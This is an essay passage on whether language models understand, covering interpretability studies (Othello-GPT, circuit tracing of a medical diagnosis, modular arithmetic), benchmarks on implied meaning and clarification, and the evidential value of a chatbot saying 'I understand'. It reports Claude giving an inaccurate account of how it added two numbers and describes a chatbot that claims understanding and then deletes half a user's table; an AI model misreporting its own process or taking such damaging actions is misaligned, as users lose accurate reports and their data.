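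### The board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers can study what a model does, what information they can read from its internal states, and what happens when they change those states. A small model called Othello-GPT illustrates what each kind of study adds.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on records of the board game Othello, written as lists of moves such as E3, D3, C5. They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Because a disc can change colour after it is placed, the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

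The model almost always predicted legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of the training data. About a quarter of all possible games begin that way, so it couldn't simply have memorised games. But it might still have relied on rules of thumb about which moves tend to come early or late.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Simple probes did badly, while more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. A sceptic could say that this proved little, because someone who knows what to look for can find jet streams in the numbers of a climate model, but nobody thinks the climate model understands jet streams.

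Neel Nanda and colleagues weakened this objection by changing the question. Instead of black and white, they looked for "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Simple probes now recovered the board almost perfectly. A simple probe only computes

w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers the probe learned. A result above zero means that the property is present. Such a probe can do very little working out of its own, so the model must already have arranged the information in a usable way.

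The model might still have ignored this information, so both teams tested whether editing it changed the model's predictions. When Li and colleagues changed the internal record of a disc from black to white, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board, which means its predictions depended on that record.

The model did not depend entirely on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that it seemed to rely less on the board in the last moves of a game, perhaps because rules of thumb are good enough when few squares are free. Later work found that the model also uses many narrow rules, including one that updates certain squares only after a move to A4. Othello is also a closed world of 64 squares with no hidden information. Like a Java program, it consists almost entirely of structure, so a model can learn nearly all there is to know about the game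 without knowing what a disc is.

### Tracing a diagnosis

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic applied similar methods to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was in public use. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) discusses one case in detail. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom a doctor should check for. Its leading answer was "visual disturbances", followed by excess protein in the urine.

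A doctor would approve of both, because they are signs of preeclampsia, a pregnancy complication that the prompt didn't mention. But the model could have reached them in two ways. It could have connected the symptoms with the disease and the disease with its other signs, or relied directly on which words tend to occur together in medical writing.

To find out, the researchers had to separate the model's features, which are directions in its activations that each represent something. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the model's computations using units that are mostly inactive, so that each active unit is easier to interpret. Contributions to these units add up, so the researchers could calculate how much each unit activated later ones. They then removed the least important links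 to produce a map of the computation.

On the map, the symptoms led to features for preeclampsia, and those led to its other signs. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile ducts, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the leading answer changed to "decreased appetite", a sign of the bile duct disorder.

This is much better evidence of understanding than a correct answer alone, because it shows that the answer depended on a state that represented the disease. But it covers only one prompt, and the map is approximate, with error terms for whatever it leaves unexplained. The same model might use a worse method to diagnose another patient.

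### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz sort findings like these into three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal feature brings together the many ways a thing can appear. For example, a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to photographs and to descriptions in many languages, and reaches its highest values only for that bridge. When Anthropic set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

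A model has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects such features into facts, for example that Michael Jordan played basketball, or tracks a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does. It reaches principled understanding when it replaces a collection of facts with a rule that covers them all.

The best example of a network learning a rule is a tiny one that Nanda and colleagues trained on sums modulo 113, in which the numbers start again from 0 after 112, like hours on a clock. At first it memorised the examples and did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. This improvement happened only when the training also penalised large weights, which favours a compact solution over many stored answers.

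The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. For a frequency k, it represents a number a by the angle 2πka/113, stored as a cosine and a sine, and combines two numbers using the school formula

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the corresponding one for sines. It then scores each possible answer c by roughly

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13 modulo 113. With k = 1 alone, 13 scores 1 and 12 scores 0.998, which is too close. With k = 28, chosen here for illustration, 12 scores only 0.01, but 9 scores 0.998. Only 13 scores 1 at every frequency, and the network separates it from the other answers by adding the scores from five frequencies.

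An obvious objection is that a pocket calculator also contains a rule for addition, and nobody says that it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that engineers put the rule into the calculator, whereas the network learned it. This matters if understanding is an achievement, but it seems odd that two devices running the same rule should differ in understanding only because of how they got it. A better reply is that the calculator's rule is connected to nothing else, while a language model can at least use its rule in other tasks. Queloz and Beckmann describe research on Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose language model, which uses the same 28 neurons for plain sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6, and later layers turn 14 into February.

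### Many mechanisms, one answer

Finding a good mechanism in a model doesn't show that the mechanism produces the model's answers. In 2025 Beckmann and Queloz described models as a "motley mix" of memorised answers, shortcuts and general procedures, all running at once. They thought this mix made whatever understanding a model has harder to trust. In a 2026 paper they called models polyphonic and added that some of the shortcuts may be part of the understanding.

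They compare a model to a jury whose members change every morning. Each day's jurors read the notes on a shared table, work on different parts of the case and leave their own notes, some of them mistaken. On the last day the jury gives a single verdict, although no juror has seen the whole case.

Claude seems to add 36 and 59 using two pathways. One estimates the sum at about 92, the other determines that it ends in 5, and combining them gives 95. If a user asks how it got the answer, Claude describes adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, which is a sound method but not the one it used. In people, explaining a method and carrying it out usually go together, but in a model they can come from separate mechanisms.

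Queloz and Beckmann use the term "sound circuitry" for a set of features, connections and procedures whose structure roughly matches the relevant part of the world, and which would reliably give correct results if the model used it properly. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case when

1. it contains sound circuitry for the task,
2. the case activates that circuitry,
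3. the model applies it to the case correctly, and
4. it controls the output.

The depth of a model's understanding is then how accurate and general its circuitry is, and the hold is how reliably that circuitry governs what the model does.

A model with deep understanding can therefore still give wrong answers. Researchers found a circuit that correctly judges whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but other mechanisms override it when the premises are absurd. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. In another case, models balanced brackets incorrectly because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

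Correct answers can also mislead us about what a model understands. Researchers trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and it did well. But it had partly learned which actors' names went with good reviews, and swapping one name for another often reversed its classification.

A model may also have more than one good mechanism for the same task. In GPT-2, repeated searches for a small circuit that could sustain performance on a task found different circuits with little overlap. If a known circuit is inactive, the model may be using a different one.

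The definition lets researchers check whether a model understands, which suits Queloz and Beckmann's purpose, since they hold that people can't avoid that question when deciding whether to trust an answer. But it could also be used to excuse failures, because anyone can say that a model understood and that the right mechanism was outweighed by others this time. That is a fair explanation for the brackets, where researchers found the mechanism and strengthened it, but only a guess where nobody has looked. The definition also requires an independent reason to interpret an internal state as standing for preeclampsia rather than for something else with the same connections, so it depends on an answer to the relabelling problem without supplying one.

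### Right definition, wrong rhyme

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis and colleagues, describes a failure by GPT-4o. The model correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it matched a line ending in "out" with one ending in "soft", then correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call this an illusion of understanding, and name it after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

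Queloz and Beckmann object that there is plainly something behind this façade, since GPT-4o could state the rule and spot the mistake. They say the knowledge didn't guide its writing. That describes the rhyme fairly, but the behaviour alone can't show whether the model lacked a mechanism for writing to a scheme or had one and failed to use it.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and it isn't clear how often current models fail this way. A model that reasons before it answers can draft a line, check the rhyme and replace it. Queloz and Beckmann cite Venhoff and colleagues, who found that a base model already had the skills involved, such as checking and backtracking, and that a simple program for choosing when to use them closed most of the gap with a fully trained reasoning model. People also break rules they know, as when a student defines a comma splice and then writes one, but few people who had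 just explained ABAB would offer "soft" as a rhyme for "out".

### A map of Manhattan

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on taxi routes through Manhattan, each given as a start, a destination and a list of turns. The most accurate model chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed a map from its routes, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other roads. They concluded that the model had not learned anything close to the city's real layout.

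Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the same model. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from its activations with at least 90% accuracy. The map was less clear about the streets connecting them. When they inserted an intersection into the model's activations and then gave it a turn, the representation of the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. Editing the model's record of the taxi's location changed the next move in the expected way, so the model was using the map.

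The model still made illegal moves on 8.5% of rides in the test used for Vafa and colleagues' drawing, and on 25.6% in a test that kept forcing the taxi off its route. Both tests differed greatly from its training conditions. In the first, journeys typically began 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training. Late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the model's activations, so the signal for a wrong intersection can then become the strongest. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the right signal or removed the interference, the probability of an illegal move fell sharply.

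Vafa and colleagues were right that the model's routes were unreliable, but that didn't show that its map was incoherent. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, the model's understanding of the streets was deep but had a weak hold in unusual conditions.

These small models were trained only on taxi routes, so the result doesn't tell us how accurately a current chatbot represents Manhattan. The result also depends on the training method. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network on Vafa and colleagues' data to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, and the routes it produced implied a visibly more accurate map. Also, a person who takes a wrong turn after a long detour may still know the streets well.

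### Likely answers and unlikely ones

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues argue in *Embers of Autoregression* (2024) that training on prediction shapes how models behave afterwards. Because pretraining rewards predicting probable text, a model may do better when the right answer is probable. By contrast, a system that relied only on the rule for decoding a simple cipher would do equally well on likely and unlikely sentences, because the rule is the same for both.

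It isn't clear how strongly current models still favour probable answers. They can avoid the problem by writing and running a short program that decodes the message exactly, but the tendency may remain.

People make similar mistakes. They overlook misprints in familiar phrases, and they judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion, much as the model did with the argument about apples and institutions. But a person who knows the cipher can decide to ignore their expectations about the sentence and work through it letter by letter. Training models to reason step by step may give them some of this control.

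### Who did what to whom

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, but understanding them requires telling the two events apart. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared how four models represent sentences of this sort. People judged "The lawyer saved the author" to be closer to "The author was saved by the lawyer", which describes the same event, than to "The author saved the lawyer". In the models, overall similarity depended on grammar rather than on who saved whom. Some attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between words, tracked the roles reliably, so the information was available, but it influenced the models less than it influences people.

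*When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025), a brain-imaging study in the journal *eLife*, makes a stronger comparison between models and people. (Fodor here is the neuroscientist James Fodor, not the philosopher Jerry Fodor.) The researchers scanned 30 people as they read 108 sentences. Some sentences used nearly the same words in different roles, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, reported the study as evidence that models organise the meaning of sentences differently from people.

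For every pair of sentences, the researchers calculated how similar the brain's two responses were and how similar a model's two representations were, then correlated the two sets of similarities. They also asked 502 other people to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning. The table gives the correlations for the 918 pairs that shared most of their words.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
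|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Five transformer models, averaged | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of each sentence's structure | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word vectors sorted by role, such as doer and receiver | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| People's ratings | about 0 | |
| GPT-4's ratings, when asked directly | | 0.838 |

The methods that explicitly record who did what matched the brain data better than the transformers did, although none matched it well. People's ratings were almost unrelated to the brain data, even though the raters clearly understood the sentences. A score near zero on this test therefore can't show that a model fails to understand. GPT-4 came closer to people's ratings than anything else the researchers tried.

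Fodor and colleagues say their results don't show that transformers fail to represent roles. They conclude only that transformers don't combine the information into a representation like the brain's. Most of the models they scored were small by current standards, though Llama 3 did little better. Fodor and Wehbe (2026) reanalysed recordings of three people listening to about 20 hours of stories. They found that information about individual words accounted for about 60% of the brain activity the models could explain, and grammar and roles for about 30%. With natural stories, then, the match between models and brain activity depends on more than vocabulary.

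Researchers disagree about how far a match between a model and the brain bears on understanding. Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, argues that even a good match doesn't identify the mechanism either one uses. By the same reasoning, a poor match doesn't show that the model lacks a good mechanism of its own. Denning and colleagues point out that it is also unclear how accurately people work out who did what to whom from grammar alone. A hurried reader may well take "The dog was bitten by the man" to describe the more familiar event, a dog biting a man.

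### Proofs that nobody had written

The strongest behavioural evidence for understanding comes from mathematics. In 2026 AI solved some of the field's most famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about the exponent that describes how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a model that only repeated what experts write would have given the wrong answer.

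If understanding is an ability, these results are about as strong as behavioural evidence for it can be, at least for the mathematics involved. They also make it hard to believe that such systems rely only on memorised answers and shallow shortcuts. They are weaker evidence of how the systems found the proofs. A system can make many attempts and keep the one that a proof checker accepts. The checker confirms that each step follows, but it doesn't test whether the system grasped why the whole argument works.

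In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accept that AI can solve major problems but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They seem mainly to mean the understanding that mathematicians gain from a proof, so the declaration doesn't settle whether a model understands anything.

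To test how well a model understands a theorem it has proved, a mathematician could remove one assumption, ask which step now fails, and then check whether the model avoids that step when it tries to prove the theorem without the assumption. The last check matters because a model may explain a method it doesn't use. Claude, for example, could explain how to carry the one when adding without ever having done so.

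## What a user means: intention, context and the reply "I understand"

A model that understands tables still has to work out what a user wants done with one. The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it. "Can you fix it?" is literally a question about ability, but a user who types it after complaining about a long table is making a request.

Grice argued in 1957 that a speaker means something by an utterance when they intend it to affect a listener, and intend this to happen partly because the listener recognises that intention. Someone who leaves a rival's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to suspect the rival. But they don't mean anything by the handkerchief, because the plan works only if the detective doesn't recognise their intention. Bender and Koller's "communicative intent" is close to this idea of speaker meaning.

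Grice also described how listeners work out what a speaker means. They assume that the speaker is cooperating by saying enough but not too much, and by being truthful, relevant and clear. If a reference for a philosophy job praises only the candidate's English and punctuality, it seems to leave out what matters, so the reader concludes that the writer had nothing better to say. Grice called this kind of suggestion a conversational implicature. "Can you fix it?" works similarly. The user presumably knows that the chatbot can edit tables, so a plain "Yes" would be useless, and the chatbot should treat the question as a request.

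This reasoning doesn't show whether the user wants smaller type or fewer rows. To work out what a speaker means, a listener has to infer as much as the context allows and notice what remains unclear. Models have different problems with these two tasks.

### Working out what a speaker implies

A stern father who asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she plays a video game is scolding her. A panicked student who asks her classmates the same question is closer to confessing. *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) uses such cases to test whether models can infer an implied meaning from the situation. The model reads a question and a description of who is asking it, then picks the implied comment from five options. The wrong options would suit the same question in other situations, so the wording alone isn't enough to identify the answer.

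GPT-4o wrote most of the material, and Arai and Ren kept only items on which at least four out of five people agreed. On 400 hard items, twelve models scored between 45% and 67%, with GPT-5 at 62% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 65%. People averaged 88%. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering made little difference.

Arai and Ren chose the items in a way that exaggerates this gap. Every item had already passed a test of agreement among people, and some entered the hard set because models disagreed with people about them. The errors are more informative than the scores. In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." The model read an insult into the question, whereas critics often say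 that models take people too literally.

Performance also depends on how much a speaker leaves unsaid. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026), which tests models on indirect remarks paired with pictures, found that they coped with moderately indirect English but struggled with few explicit cues. In Korean, where the meaning depended more on social relations and cultural expectations, they began to fail at lower levels of indirectness.

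The wording of a request can affect how well a model carries it out. *Lost in the Request* (2026) reworded requests to agents that handle email. Indirect wording lowered performance in all six combinations of model and system, and significantly in five of them. Part of this drop may come from lost information, since the indirect versions often left out the verb that named the task. More capable models weren't necessarily more robust to rewording. GPT-5.6-terra did best on the original requests, but changes of style or dialect affected it significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons, compared with one for Kimi-K2.6.

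A poor reply doesn't prove that the model missed the speaker's intention. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tested six small open models on messages from people sharing something they had made, such as a birdhouse. Some senders said they were proud of it and rarely showed their work, while others asked for blunt criticism. The messages then ended with identical words. A probe of the models' activations at the end of the message could tell the two wishes apart almost perfectly, even with phrasings that weren't in its training data. When senders only hinted at what they wanted, for example by calling the object a birthday present or part of a portfolio, the probe was still right 87% to 95% of the time.

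Yet three of the six models respected a wish for simple recognition only 57% to 65% of the time, and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. The other three respected it 82% to 93% of the time. When Kwon strengthened a pattern of activation closely tied to the intention, the figures for the first three rose to between 85% and 98%. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, those models represented the intention, but it only weakly influenced what they did. Kwon tested this effect on behaviour for only one pair of intentions, and the adjustment could also make a model override an explicit request, so it isn't a ready-made remedy.

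### Settling what the words leave open

When the context doesn't make clear what a speaker means, people work it out together. The psychologist Herbert Clark called this grounding. This is the conversational sense of the word distinguished at the start. It produces common ground, which is what two people both know and take each other to know.

In Clark and Edward Schaefer's account, a speaker presents an utterance, and the listener then gives evidence of having understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. A nod or an "I see" is weak evidence because it reveals little about how the listener interpreted the words. A paraphrase is stronger because the speaker can check it for mistakes. How much evidence people need depends on what is at stake. A nurse writing down a dose over the telephone reads it back, while a friend agreeing to see a film usually doesn't repeat the plan.

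In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 with people, using real conversations in which one person was teaching, giving emotional support or asking for a donation. GPT-3.5 wrote its own version of each of that person's turns, given the same preceding conversation. On average, its versions were 77.5% less likely than the person's own turns to contain a clarification question, a follow-up question or a message that only acknowledged what the other person had said.

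Training on human preferences may have contributed to this. In emotional-support conversations, a Mistral model asked follow-up questions in 20% of its messages before such training and 16% afterwards, while its bare acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. The margins of error overlap, but the direction is worrying because a model that only acknowledges a message sounds attentive without learning more about what the user means.

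Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied logs of real use. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and chatbots in 2%, so the paper claims that models are three times less likely to clarify than humans. But in a separate set of conversations, people playing the assistant also asked in only 2% of their turns. However, chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants, and users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with chatbots, compared with 3% with people. The two sets of conversations involved different tasks, so these comparisons are rough.

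The chatbots also produced many acknowledgements, which seems to contradict the 2023 result. The earlier study counted a message as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else, whereas the later one also counted phrases such as "I can help you write a story" at the start of a longer reply. A chatbot's "I understand" usually appears there too. Shaikh and colleagues say these phrases give a false sense of understanding.

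### How often current models ask

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (November 2026), Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested models on requests adapted from ones people had sent to a commercial assistant. They took complete requests, such as one for a five-point summary of an article's economic implications, and either obscured the goal ("Work on this article, five bullet points") or removed details as well ("Help me work on this article"). The table shows how often each model's first response was a question.

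| Model | Goal obscured | Goal and details obscured | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with a prompt encouraging questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after training to ask | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

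Zhang and colleagues take the prompt's effect as evidence that the model already had the ability to ask. The last column casts doubt on this, because the prompted model asked about complete requests nearly as often as about vague ones. The prompt made the model ask more often but did little to improve its judgement of when to ask. The training, which rewarded each question for the information it obtained, did produce that judgement. Newer models were already available when the study appeared, and they may ask more often.

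*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found a related gap in older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of them labelled 60% to 80% of ambiguous questions as ambiguous when asked to judge them. But when the same questions came as ordinary queries, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. Since a model that labelled everything ambiguous would catch every ambiguous question, the high labelling rates are weaker evidence of hidden awareness than the paper's title suggests.

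Results in programming are similar. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), nearly all models, including GPT-5, asked fewer questions about ambiguous coding tasks than the tasks required. Extra reasoning improved their code but did not lead them to ask more questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more, but many of its questions missed the important ambiguities. Some current agents can ask good questions. In an example from *AM-Bench* (2026), an agent given incomplete instructions for filtering bank transactions asked which company to look for, where to save the results and what format to use.

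*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people talking through a shared task rarely asked about an ambiguous reference. They usually acted on a guess and dealt with any confusion later, while models sometimes asked at once. Rarely asking is therefore not a fault unless the guesses cause serious problems or are hard to correct.

### When a request arrives in pieces

A person who guesses wrong can usually recover when more information arrives, but models seem to do this less well. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete requests into parts and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. One request was an arithmetic problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. Two melt every 15 minutes, but the user mentions this last. A model that answers before then will give three hours. It should then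 change its answer to five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

Across 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39%. When the models received all the pieces of the request in one list, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the request hadn't removed the information they needed. Their best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled, so they mainly became less reliable. Models tended to fill gaps with assumptions, propose a full answer too soon and then build on it even after new information had shown it to be wrong.

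The problem has become somewhat smaller. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test with newer models and found a 33% drop. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, report that GPT-5.2 fell from about 91% to 48.5% on four of the tasks. They separate working out the request from carrying it out:

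P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C).

Here C is the conversation so far, I is a possible intention, R is a response, and the sum is over all possible intentions. A model can be excellent at carrying out each intention and still fail because it gives too much weight to the wrong one. Liu and colleagues argue that bigger models and better training alone can't solve this, because the user has left out information and the model falls back on what an average user would want.

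That explains bad guesses early in a conversation, but by the end of these tests the user has supplied everything. When a second model rewrote the whole conversation as one clear request, GPT-5.2's score rose to 72.6%, so the conversation already contained much of what it needed. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, also show that training can help a lot. They trained five small models to wait or ask when information was missing, and then to answer as they would have answered a single complete request. On school mathematics problems, these models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. Most of the loss on such problems therefore seems to come from committing to an answer too early.

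Models also have difficulty when users change their minds. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that average scores fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as conversations contained more instructions that the user had since replaced or withdrawn. Even telling the models exactly what the user now wanted didn't restore their single-message performance, which suggests that the abandoned instructions still influenced them.

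### A good and a bad reply to one request

These results raise the question of when a chatbot should ask. Let p be the probability that its best guess is right, w the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and q the cost of asking. If an answer from the user would settle the matter, asking is better than guessing when

q < (1 − p) · w.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "The table is too long. Can you fix it?" The chatbot estimates a 60% chance that they want fewer rows and a 40% chance that they want smaller type. These numbers and the times below are invented. Restoring wrongly deleted rows would take the user ten minutes, so deleting rows would waste an expected 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes. Asking which they meant would take the user one minute. Undoing a change of type size would take half a minute, so trying smaller type would waste an expected 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 minutes. The chatbot should therefore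 try smaller type first, even though the user is more likely to want fewer rows, because a change of type size is easy to undo.

A good reply would be "I've made the type in the sales table smaller so that all the rows fit on one page. If you wanted fewer rows, which ones should I drop?" This names the table and the change, so the user can quickly check both guesses. If fitting every row would make the type too small to read, the chatbot should ask before changing anything.

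In the original, bad reply, the chatbot says "I understand what you mean" and deletes half the rows. Its guess about what the user wanted was reasonable, but it acted on that guess in a damaging way and gave the user nothing to check. The user might not notice until somebody at a meeting asks about a missing region.

### Three readings of "I understand what you mean"

The sentence in the bad reply can do several jobs, and each can succeed or fail separately.

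| Reading | What makes it good | What makes it bad |
|---|---|---|
| Report on an internal state | The model represents what the user wants, and this representation guides its reply | The model represents a different wish, or the right one has no effect on the reply |
| Acknowledgement | The model has interpreted the request well enough for the conversation to move on | The request is still open in a way that matters, and the words discourage the user from checking |
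| Promise about what comes next | The model goes on to do what the user wanted | The model does something else |

Taken as a report, "I understand" means more than "I am confident that I understand", because understanding what someone means requires being right about it. The report is therefore false if the model has misidentified the user's intention, however clearly it represents the wrong one. Whether a model can understand without conscious experience depends on the wider dispute about understanding, but a wrong interpretation makes the report false on every view.

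An acknowledgement such as "I understand" is mainly a signal to continue. People say "I see" on the telephone without first checking that they understand, and nobody accuses them of lying if they later need to ask a question. The signal misleads when the listener should have raised a question or problem instead.

A model can keep the promise even when the report is false. A chatbot that shrinks every table it receives would please this user by luck. The reverse happened in Kwon's experiment, where some models represented a wish for recognition and then offered criticism. If such a model had begun with "I understand", it would have been partly right about its internal state but would have broken the promise in its next sentence.

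### Whether the statement is evidence

How much a user learns from the sentence depends on how often the model produces it in each case:

P("I understand" | it has understood) / P("I understand" | it has not).

Suppose a model says "I understand" 90% of the time when it has understood and 30% of the time when it hasn't. The reply is three times as likely when the model has understood, so a user who thought the chance of understanding was 50% should raise it to 75%. If the model says "I understand" 90% of the time in both cases, the reply should not change the user's estimate.

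Training can easily push the ratio towards 1, since raters may reward the phrase even when it is false. Developers also write rules about what their models should say about themselves. The logs that Shaikh and colleagues studied contain many acknowledgements alongside many user corrections, which fits a low ratio, though the study didn't measure it. To measure it, researchers could give a model requests with known intentions, record when it says it understands, and compare its success with and without the phrase.

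The reply "I understand" would be better evidence of understanding if models could examine their own states. *Asymmetric Communication* describes an experiment in which the researcher Jack Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and then asked the model about its internal state. The inserted concept sometimes influenced the answer. Lindsey concluded that current models have a limited form of introspective awareness that is highly unreliable and depends on context. In other experiments, researchers trained models to behave in a particular way, and the models could describe that tendency when asked. So a model's statements about itself are not always just borrowed from human writing, but they can be wrong. For example, Claude said it had carried the one when adding two numbers, though it had worked out the sum differently.

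A model with perfect introspection could report how it had interpreted a request, but whether that interpretation is right depends on what the user meant. A person can accurately report that they took "fix it" to mean "delete some rows" and still have misunderstood the request. A paraphrase is therefore more useful than the reply "I understand", because it shows the interpretation to the user, who can say whether it is correct.

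### Does the human side supply the meaning?

Enzo Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* draws on Wittgenstein to argue that an exchange with a chatbot has only one full participant. The chatbot produces words, but people decide whether they are correct and answer for the consequences, and the words count for something only because people take them up. The paper also uses the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that to assert something is to take on a commitment. Others can challenge that commitment, and a speaker who can't defend it loses standing, but a chatbot has no such standing to lose. On this view, a chatbot that replies "I understand what you mean" isn't making a promise, though a person may treat its words as one.

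Fenoglio doesn't think better models would change this, because what matters is having a position in a practice where people hold one another to account, and behaviour can't show that a system has that position. The argument is convincing for promises. If a shop's chatbot promises a refund that never arrives, the customer complains to the shop, and it would make no sense to demand compensation from the model.

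Fenoglio's argument is less convincing about whether a model has worked out what someone wants. The user wanted smaller type before the chatbot replied, and reading the reply generously won't restore the deleted rows. If an agent edits a file that nobody opens for a week, the edit matches or fails to match the user's intention before anyone sees it. Fenoglio can answer that a bad edit is a mistake only by the user's standard. But a human assistant's work is also judged by what the client wanted, and nobody concludes that the client supplied the assistant's understanding.

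The human assistant, unlike the model, does have something at stake. An assistant who keeps deleting the wrong rows will have to apologise and may lose the job. Developers could build an agent that remembers a client's corrections and loses access to the client's files if it repeats the mistake. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system real standing. A sceptic would say the agent's owner still bears the loss, since losing access matters to the owner and perhaps not to the agent.

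## Whether to say that AI "understands", and what the word does to readers

Developers, researchers and journalists say that AI systems "understand" things, and critics were objecting to this long before language models existed. Critics say the word is often inaccurate and leads people to trust the systems too much. Defenders of the word reply that we need it, or something very like it, to tell trustworthy answers from untrustworthy ones.

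### A program called UNDERSTAND

In the 1970s, AI programmers often gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. The names made no difference to what the computer did. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called them "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (McDermott, 1976). He wrote that a programmer who names a main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent", and may mislead many people, himself most of all. He advised renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it performed some part of understanding.

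*Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, quotes an example from Drew McDermott. A program might store the fact that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). If the programmer renames the second item, this becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), and it is no longer obvious that the program knows anything about happiness. The English names supplied meaning only to the people reading the code.

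At about the same time, Herbert Simon observed in *Artificial Intelligence Systems That Understand* that AI researchers were using the word "understanding" more and more. He thought they probably used mental terms more freely than experimental psychologists, many of whom still distrusted such terms.

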